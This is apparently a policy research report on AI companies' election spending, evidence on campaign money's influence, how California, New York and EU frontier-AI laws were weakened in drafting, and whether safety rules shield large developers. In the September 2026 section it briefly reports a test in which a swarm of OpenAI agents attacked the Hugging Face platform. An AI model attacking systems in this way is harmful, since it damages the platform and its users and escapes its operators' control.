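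Donors have a reason to support candidates who don't need their help. A member of Congress in a safe seat may serve for decades and will probably take a call from a group that spent $150,000 on advertisements supporting them.

AI groups did badly in the few close general elections they entered. Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Candidates it had supported in North Carolina and Montana also lost. But the country swung toward the Democrats, so these Republicans might have lost by more without the money. The November results are also a poor test of the money's effect, because Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

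Primaries are a better test, because voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. White's tracker, *Election results*, covers 88 seats where crypto or AI groups spent money on the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 (91 percent). But only 72 percent of their money was spent on the winning side, which suggests that they lost more often where they spent most.

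Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won House seats with Public First's support. If its money decided either race, Public First influenced Congress by helping to elect someone who already agreed with it, rather than by changing a member's opinions.

Donors can also back a winning candidate who disagrees with them on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

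### The cryptocurrency precedent

Leading the Future copied its approach from the crypto industry. In the 2024 elections, the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $133 million on advertisements that never mentioned crypto, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026). It spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million opposing Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the Banking Committee. Both lost, and Fairshake claimed credit for Brown's defeat.

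In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry had wanted such a law because it would make the tokens respectable to banks and large investors. The House also passed the Clarity Act, which would give much of crypto oversight to a smaller regulator that the industry prefers.

This legislation might have passed without the $133 million. The 2024 elections gave Republicans the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and most Republicans already favoured lighter rules for crypto. President Trump had promised to help the industry, and his family owned crypto businesses. Party allegiance explains less about the 18 Democratic senators who voted for the GENIUS Act, since their party's leaders were divided over it. Some of them had received Fairshake's help, but Fairshake chooses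 candidates who already seem friendly to crypto, so their votes don't prove that the help mattered.

The industry's next bill, the Clarity Act, stalled in the Senate in September 2026 because it could not get 60 votes, partly over concerns about Trump's own crypto interests, according to IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'*. At the time, Fairshake still had its reputation for ending careers. Two months later, Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto spending. The bill stalled when fear of Fairshake was greatest, which suggests that fear alone is not enough to pass a law.

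AI companies will probably find the crypto industry's model harder to use. Few voters had strong views on stablecoins, so a senator could please the industry with little political risk. But in NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The crypto industry also largely agreed on what it wanted, whereas AI companies are funding both sides.

### What research says about campaign money

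The best evidence on access comes from *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had given money to political campaigns. The group told a random third of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents.

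Among offices that didn't know about the donations, 2.4 percent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 percent of those that knew. Counting meetings with other senior staff raises the figures to 5.5 and 18.8 percent. Because the offices that knew were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to donors having more in common with the politicians they visited.

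The size of the effect is uncertain because the lower figure for top-level meetings represents only 3 offices of 127 and the higher one 8 of 64. All the offices were dealing with a liberal group, and the visitors were ordinary donors, not companies that had spent millions. Kalla and Broockman also measured who got meetings, not what the politicians did afterwards.

Most studies have found that campaign contributions have little effect on how legislators vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 of these studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. In their own analysis, party, constituents and legislators' beliefs explained votes far better than contributions did.

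They also argued that if contributions bought policy, they would be such a bargain that companies would give far more, until the bargain disappeared. Campaigns for federal office in 2000 cost about $3 billion, while the federal government spent about $2 trillion a year. They concluded that most donors give for the same reasons people join a party or attend a rally.

This argument works less well for AI. Suppose a proposed law would reduce the value of a trillion-dollar company by 1 percent, or $10 billion. A $25 million gift would be worth making if it reduced the law's chance of passing by a quarter of a percentage point. No study of votes could detect an effect that small, so the gift can be a rational expense for the company even though researchers will never find its effect.

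The studies that Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed also predate the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to super PACs. They mostly concern direct gifts, which the law limited to $10,000 per candidate per election cycle from a company's political committee, rather than anything like an $8 million attack. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams estimated in *The Business of American Democracy* (2016) that *Citizens United* raised Republicans' chance of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. If that is right, unlimited spending can affect policy by changing who gets elected, even if it never changes a legislator's mind.

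Looking only at floor votes can also miss influence at earlier stages, when committees drop most bills and rewrite others. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three House committees in *Buying Time* (1990) and found that money affected how hard members worked on a bill more than how they voted. A sympathetic member who receives money may spend weeks drafting amendments, while a mild opponent who receives it may stay away.

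The legislative process favours donors who want to prevent a law, because a bill can fail in committee, in either chamber, or through a filibuster or a veto. Leading the Future can block a bill that Public First supports by winning at any one of these stages.

### What would show an effect on AI law?

A correlation between money and votes would not show that the money changed the votes, since Leading the Future looks for candidates who already agree with it. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing districts where a candidate it supported barely won with districts where one barely lost, because luck largely decides races that close. But the comparison would need many close races, and AI groups avoided most of those in 2026. Researchers could also follow the same legislators over time to see whether they change position after the money arrives, and whether the change matches what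 the donor asked for.

Deterrence is harder to measure because it affects legislators whom nobody attacks. White told WUWM that super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side uses its victories as a threat. Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill carries a one-in-twenty chance of an attack like the one on Bores, and that such an attack would reduce the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the legislator's expected chance of re-election by one point (0.05 × 20). Someone who cares a great deal about AI will accept that, but someone with ten other bills to choose from may not. If a hundred legislators drop their bills for this reason, a single $8 million attack has stopped a hundred bills without the effect appearing in any voting record.

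Researchers could still look for deterrence by comparing legislators who face difficult primaries, and so have a lot to fear from a super PAC, with legislators who are retiring. If those facing difficult primaries began to sponsor fewer AI bills than the retiring group after Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, but kept sponsoring bills on other subjects at the same rate, that would be good evidence of deterrence. Bills that sponsors drafted and then abandoned would be even more informative, if their staff were willing to discuss them.

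The threat seems to have been fairly weak so far. Candidates who had defied the industry, including Doug Fiefia in Utah, won their primaries on the same day that Bores lost his. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive campaign group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be much more afraid of voters than of AI money. He would like that to be true, but the exit polls support him. However, this evidence comes from politicians who chose to fight, so it doesn't show how many others the threat kept quiet.

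### Do rival companies cancel each other out?

Public First reported spending more on elections than Leading the Future did. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that wants stronger AI safeguards and complained in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

In some races, the two sides spent similar amounts for and against the same candidate. In the Democratic primary for an Illinois House seat in March, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, and a Public First committee spent about $1 million against him (Fortune, 2026). He lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal effect, because attacks and praise work differently and some voters may resent both.

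Rival money should weaken deterrence more reliably. A legislator who expects $19 million of help against an $8 million attack has much less to fear from sponsoring a bill. But only politicians whose bills appeal to Public First and its donors can expect this protection. Someone who proposed to break up the largest AI companies, Anthropic included, might face Leading the Future's attacks without that help.

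The two networks could narrow the debate even though they oppose each other. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI". They disagree about safety rules and whether states may write them, and a politician on either side can hope for money from one of them. Neither network exists to stop data centres, although a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building one in their area.

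In 2026 voters and activists raised these subjects without the networks' help. According to NDTV Profit, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent more than $1 million against a sitting California congressman, who lost. The debate is more likely to narrow once Congress turns to details such as how quickly a company must report an incident or who may audit it. Few voters follow those questions, and the companies on both sides can afford to send someone to every meeting.

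## Were AI laws weakened between the first draft and the final text?

Comparing drafts of a law can reveal influence that votes and donations don't. If a company asks a legislator to delete a clause and the clause then disappears, the change is better evidence of the company's influence than its campaign donations are. But it doesn't show why the legislator agreed. The clause may have been unworkable, or the legislator may have given it up to win votes.

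Whether a law was weakened also depends on which draft the final text is compared with. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It became much stricter in July and lost several of its new duties in September, so the final text is stricter than the first draft but weaker than the July version.

### California's first attempt

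California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. At first, developers could exempt a model by certifying that it had no hazardous capabilities. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to remove that exemption, require outside audits from 2028, and forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm (*SB 1047*, 2024). The bill became stricter even though trade associations already opposed it.

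On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe precautions, and that the law should instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Some of the requests he refused reappeared a year later in SB 53:

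| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after August | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but a supervisory board remained | No new regulator |
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Plans had to meet a standard of "reasonable care" | Companies decide |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
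| Drop whistleblower rules for contractors | Narrowed | Contractors not protected |
| Drop the duty of cloud companies to check their customers | Kept | No such duty |
| Make a developer share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe | The plan's quality would help show whether the developer took reasonable care | No such rule |

SB 53 does not include the last item, which Anthropic called the core of its proposal. That item could also have cost developers the most.

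The table shows a close match, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Wiener relied partly on Anthropic's input for the 2024 changes. But Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, and some of the August amendments made the bill stricter. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that these amendments would require developers to publish their safety plans. The state would also write binding rules for auditors and could seek penalties against auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

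Wiener said he had addressed the "core concerns" of industry leaders and the needs of open-source AI developers, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). CalMatters (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, along with the start-up incubator Y Combinator and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. The opponents argued that the costs would hurt start-ups and that fear of lawsuits would discourage developers from releasing open models. Li had recently co-founded an AI company, so even the academic opposition had some ties to the industry.

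Some objections to the bill were sound. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer could not certify a model as harmless before training it, and the Assembly committee agreed that the exemption made little sense. Other objections were wrong. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but Brookings points out that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway, as Anthropic and others had asked. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought his amendments weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass.

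The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

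His first reason is hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53 a year later. That law has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but applies its most extensive requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves small developers freer than SB 1047 would have. His complaint about strict standards is easier to reconcile with SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. The veto also followed heavy lobbying, with 165 companies and organisations registering their opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. He could still have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave.

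### What SB 53 lost in September

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended openness about risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The report is a useful measure of the public interest because the group wrote it before the final bargaining over SB 53, and one of its leaders had opposed the previous bill.

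In July an Assembly committee added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 over the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have begun in 2030. By 5 September they had gone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed it since July "to address opposition concerns". The main changes were:

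| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue at which the fullest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Report it if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if someone dies or is injured |
| Who may change which developers the law covers | The attorney general | Only the legislature, with advice from a state department |
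| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last change made the law stricter. It came after the committee's chair asked Wiener why he had chosen 100. Another late amendment required smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about their models. Most of the other changes favoured the companies.

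The final text of SB 53 lets a company wait to report stolen model weights until somebody is hurt. This defeats much of the rule's purpose, because the state needs to know about a theft before the thief uses the model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards.

SB 53's $1 million penalty is also small, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold. SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which meant a cap of at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. SB 53's fine is for failing to meet the law's duties, such as publishing a plan or reporting an incident, and is not compensation for deaths. The Public Press's calculation that SB 53 charges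 a company $20,000 per life for an accident that kills 50 people is therefore misleading.

It is unclear who asked for which change. Wiener's communications director told the Public Press that the September amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, campaign groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who had made the individual edits, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

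At the bill's final committee hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, described the amendments as the result of negotiations with the governor's administration and others (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). The main trade groups still did not support the bill. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. Legislators did not grant this. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that it would formalise what the company and several competitors already did.

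The sponsors may have been right to accept the cuts. Suppose the July text would have done 10 units of good but had a 30 percent chance of the governor's signature, while the September text would do 4 units of good and had a 90 percent chance. The weaker bill would then have the higher expected benefit, 3.6 units against 3. But this does not rule out capture. If lobbying was the reason the governor would probably have vetoed the stricter text, the industry weakened the bill by influencing him, and the sponsors chose the better of the options they had left.

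Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which makes it harder to argue that California had to drop compulsory audits because no legislature would accept them.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*. As late as early October, the Public Press wrote that New York's bill might have withstood the lobbying better than California's.

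By December the RAISE Act had lost much of this advantage. City & State New York (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. The legislature's leaders got her to strengthen the proposal, and she signed the bill on 19 December on condition that they amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the text she signed still had the original thresholds, so the enacted law was briefly stricter than the version she and the leaders had agreed to. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

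New York's amended RAISE Act no longer forbids the release of a dangerous model. Its maximum fines are a tenth of the original amounts, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips. The strictest duties now depend on a developer's revenue, with the same $500 million threshold as California's law, instead of its spending on computing power. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little would escape those duties, although its models could be just as dangerous. The amended law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

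New York kept some terms that are stricter than California's, including its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This power may matter more than the size of the fines, because the office can respond to new risks without waiting for the legislature.

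Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which the sponsors resisted. Hochul's public reason was that the largest technology states should share one benchmark. This is a reasonable aim, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that similar laws could make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states. Hochul signed the bill eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and she may have thought New York would be safer with a law like California's.

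But the two states could also have shared a benchmark by adopting New York's stricter terms. Because Hochul started from SB 53, her opening offer in New York already included the concessions that California's legislators had made in September, and the industry did not have to win them again.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act became stricter about general-purpose models between its first draft and its final text. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 included no duties specific to such models. But legislators considered stronger duties before settling on the final ones.

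In 2022, EU lawmakers debated whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. TIME magazine obtained documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against this. In a paper it sent to officials in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also objected to an amendment that would have classified AI as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 included neither proposal.

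This is good evidence of what OpenAI asked for, but the company's argument also had merit, because the Act classifies most AI by use, and one model can have both high-risk and harmless uses. Parliament's text would still have required every developer of a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt for many purposes, to assess and reduce the risks with the help of independent experts.

The governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of this in November 2023, when negotiations were nearly over. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had campaigned for lighter rules, Mistral with the help of its adviser Cédric O. The governments publicly argued that heavy regulation would prevent Europe from producing competitors to the American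 companies.

They got part of what they wanted. The deal negotiators reached in December imposes binding duties, but only developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce risks. Developers that publish their models' weights are also exempt from some paperwork unless the models pose systemic risk. The changes mainly helped smaller developers, including European ones. In February 2024, soon after the member states had endorsed the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that they had made concessions for a European champion that was working with an American giant. They had reason to be annoyed, but the partnership does not show that Mistral's earlier arguments were insincere.

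The code of practice's list of systemic risks also got shorter. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six kinds. The final version, from July 2025, names four that every signatory must address: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It drops large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research, though signatories must still look for other systemic risks. Campaign groups complained that the companies had better access to the drafters than they did. But some safety researchers had wanted the code to concentrate on the gravest dangers, so the shorter list could also have come from their advice.

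The 2026 omnibus law, which amended the AI Act, is a clearer case of delay. It postponed most duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were overdue, which was true. Nobody has shown that the company employees and consultants on the standards committee worked slowly on purpose, but companies gained from the delay. Frontier developers gained less, because the omnibus left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

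### Which changes amount to capture?

None of these cases fully meets the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set, which requires a shift away from a clearly stated public interest and evidence that a special interest meant to cause it and did. The September 2025 cuts to SB 53 come closest. The governor's own experts had recommended independent evaluation, the legislature removed audits, and an official document attributes the change to the opposition's concerns. The opponents whose views it records were mostly business groups. But there is no proof of who asked for the audits to be removed, and the governor's staff, who also took part, may have had their own doubts. A letter or email from a company or trade group asking for the deletion would largely provide that proof. Even then the capture would be weak, because California is probably better off with SB 53 than with no law.

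The RAISE Act fits the pattern of capture, but the evidence is weaker. The industry pressed for changes and got many of them, but Hochul had other plausible reasons for copying California, and it is unclear which companies' requests she accepted. The veto of SB 1047 also fits, because Newsom's main stated objection applies even more strongly to the law he later signed. The omnibus fits as well, although the missing standards could explain most of the delay.

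The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 do not meet the standard, although they show the clearest link between a company's request and the text. Anthropic made its requests openly and gave reasons that others could challenge, independent critics shared some of its concerns, and other amendments made the bill stricter. The bill was also vetoed, so the amended text never became law. In the EU, OpenAI and the three governments clearly tried to weaken the rules on general-purpose models, but the final duties were stronger than those in the Commission's first draft and much stronger than those the three governments had proposed. The code of practice does not meet the standard either, because nobody has shown that companies caused its list of risks to be shortened, and a shorter list may be better.

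## Do safety rules protect the largest AI companies from competition?

The companies that lobbied over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly wanted weaker rules. But in 2026 two of the largest developers asked for stricter federal rules, and critics accused them of seeking protection from competitors. On this account, a leading developer asks for rules, citing safety, because it can afford to comply with them and smaller rivals cannot. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of barrier to entry.

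### The dispute of September 2026

On 9 September OpenAI published an essay in which Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules. Malone News, a newsletter that presents the campaign for AI regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture, quotes his conclusion: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited a July test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed that frontier companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic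 committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied on 13 September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He said he would see it as another bid for regulatory capture if they made their preferred regulation a condition of slowing down.

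Newspaper and website columnists also made this charge. Erick Erickson argued in Townhall that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, preferred the term "regulatory robbery", arguing that big business had created the rules and so had no need to capture them. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers this case too, because capture can happen in the text of a law. But Congress had not passed any of the disputed rules, so this was at most attempted capture.

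Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of his column, and it contains mistakes. For example, it says that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of that round lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, with Moskovitz among the other investors. Both men do fund work on AI safety, so some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups that want regulation. But Tallinn helped to found a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge in 2012, nine years before he invested in Anthropic, so he can't have started supporting such work to protect his shares, though they may give him another reason to continue.

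Critics of regulation also disagree about the market they want to protect. Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that the AI industry was "vibrant and competitive" and that overregulation was its biggest threat. Sacks described two companies that claimed to be pulling away from the rest. If they were, they needed less protection from distant rivals, and a slowdown would give those rivals time to catch up. He probably overstated their lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

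### What compliance costs a small company

Suppose a law costs every company it covers $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and reports, whatever the company's size. The burden is that cost divided by revenue:

| Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden if the law applies only from $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | None |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

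A threshold keeps every company's costs at or below 2 percent of revenue, whereas without one the smallest company bears 800 times the burden of the largest. Paying 2 percent would still take a fifth of the profit of a company with a 10 percent profit margin. A company just below the threshold would also have a reason to stay there, unless legislators phased in the duties as it grew.

If Congress required approval only for AI models above a certain size, start-ups with smaller models would not need it. Erickson seems to misunderstand this, because he writes that Anthropic would clear such a threshold and start-ups would not. Freedom Bunker reports a better argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He says rules for frontier developers alone would let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out. Such rules would not apply to most start-ups today, but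 they would affect one that tried to join the frontier.

A start-up training a frontier model has to pay for computing power as well as compliance. If a training run costs $1 billion, spending $10 million on compliance adds only 1 percent, so the price of chips would keep out far more competitors than the rules would.

This could change as computing gets cheaper. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal framework that would start with computing thresholds and later replace them with ones based on what a model can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. If Kurzweil is right about the falling price of computation, a start-up could repeat a $100 million training run for about $3 million in five years, but it might not be able to afford the $10 million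 for compliance.

In that case safety and competition conflict, because the model would be as dangerous in the start-up's hands as in Anthropic's. A government could ease the conflict by paying for the tests.

### Which rules shut out rivals?

| Rule | Effect on a smaller rival | Strength of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan, above a size threshold | None until the rival is large | Weak |
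| Wait before using a new model to build the next | Depends on which models must wait | Weak if only the leader waits |
| Get approval before training or release | Delay, and a risk of refusal | Strong |
| Control how others use a published model | May be impossible to comply | Strong |

Sacks first accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" in October 2025, soon after California enacted SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". If SB 53 protected large developers as a group, more of them would probably have supported it. The law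 may still have helped Anthropic against other large companies, since Anthropic already published a safety plan and its competitors now had to do the same.

Approval before release is a much greater threat to newcomers. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. For a frontier developer, this would work much like a licence. In August, Sacks had mocked an earlier proposal of this kind as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

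Waiting for approval hurts a start-up more than an incumbent. Suppose a start-up has $60 million and spends $5 million a month. A six-month wait would use up half its money before it could sell anything, while an incumbent could go on selling its existing model. Officials also have a reason to be slow, since the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will seldom hear about a safe model they held back. In an extreme case, the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk (major long-distance) airlines in the four decades before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

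Rules on open-weight models could remove a whole class of competitors. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but one that publishes the weights can't do either. A law that required every developer to prevent misuse would therefore end open models while allowing closed ones. This would resemble the measures against substitutes that Stigler described, such as those against margarine. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI.

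But the developer's loss of control over an open model is also the safety problem, especially if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The case for restricting an open model therefore depends on how dangerous that model is, and a ban on all open models above a modest size would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

A legal limit on the speed of AI development could even hurt the company that asks for it. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, only the leader would have to wait, and a company four months ahead could lose up to three months of its lead. But if every model above a fixed level of capability had to wait, each follower would face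 the same delay when it reached that level, and the leader would stay ahead.

### Evidence from meatpacking and data protection

The classic example of a safety law that helped large companies is the American Meat Inspection Act of 1906, which Congress passed after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described conditions in Chicago's slaughterhouses. Malone News notes that the largest packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them regain European markets that had restricted American meat. In 1906 Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for the inspectors, but they succeeded in having the Treasury continue to pay. Malone News cites the economist Patrick Newman's view that the law also imposed compliance costs on the packers' smaller competitors.

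The packers clearly influenced the law and saved money by it. But public funding spared small packers the inspectors' wages too, so it did not keep anyone out. Any barrier came from the cost of meeting the sanitary standards. The law also applied only to meat that crossed state or national borders, so a local slaughterhouse could sell within its own state without federal inspection. Customers also had good reason to want inspected meat. The case is decent evidence that large companies can profit from a safety law, but weaker evidence that they used this one to destroy their rivals.

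Data protection offers better evidence, because researchers measured a market before and after a law took effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring their audiences. A week after the EU began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation on 25 May 2018, the websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU.

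The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in the market rose by 17 percent. (Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so the figure rises when large companies gain at the expense of small ones.) Suppliers that used personal data accounted for most of the increase, and those owned by Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

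A rule can quickly give incumbents an advantage, which can then fade within months. But if it faded because websites came to expect few fines, stricter enforcement might have made it last longer.

Exempting small suppliers might not have prevented the increase in concentration, because websites chose which suppliers to drop. A website can be liable for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so a cautious owner might keep Google and drop a lesser-known company. A hospital buying an AI system might likewise prefer a large developer with a published safety plan to a start-up that the law exempts from publishing one. Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the European law, yet Google and Facebook gained from it, which is another reason not to infer regulatory capture from who benefits.

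### Mixed motives

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers wanted less competition. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI. In his version, the bootleggers are the chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed only a few AI companies.

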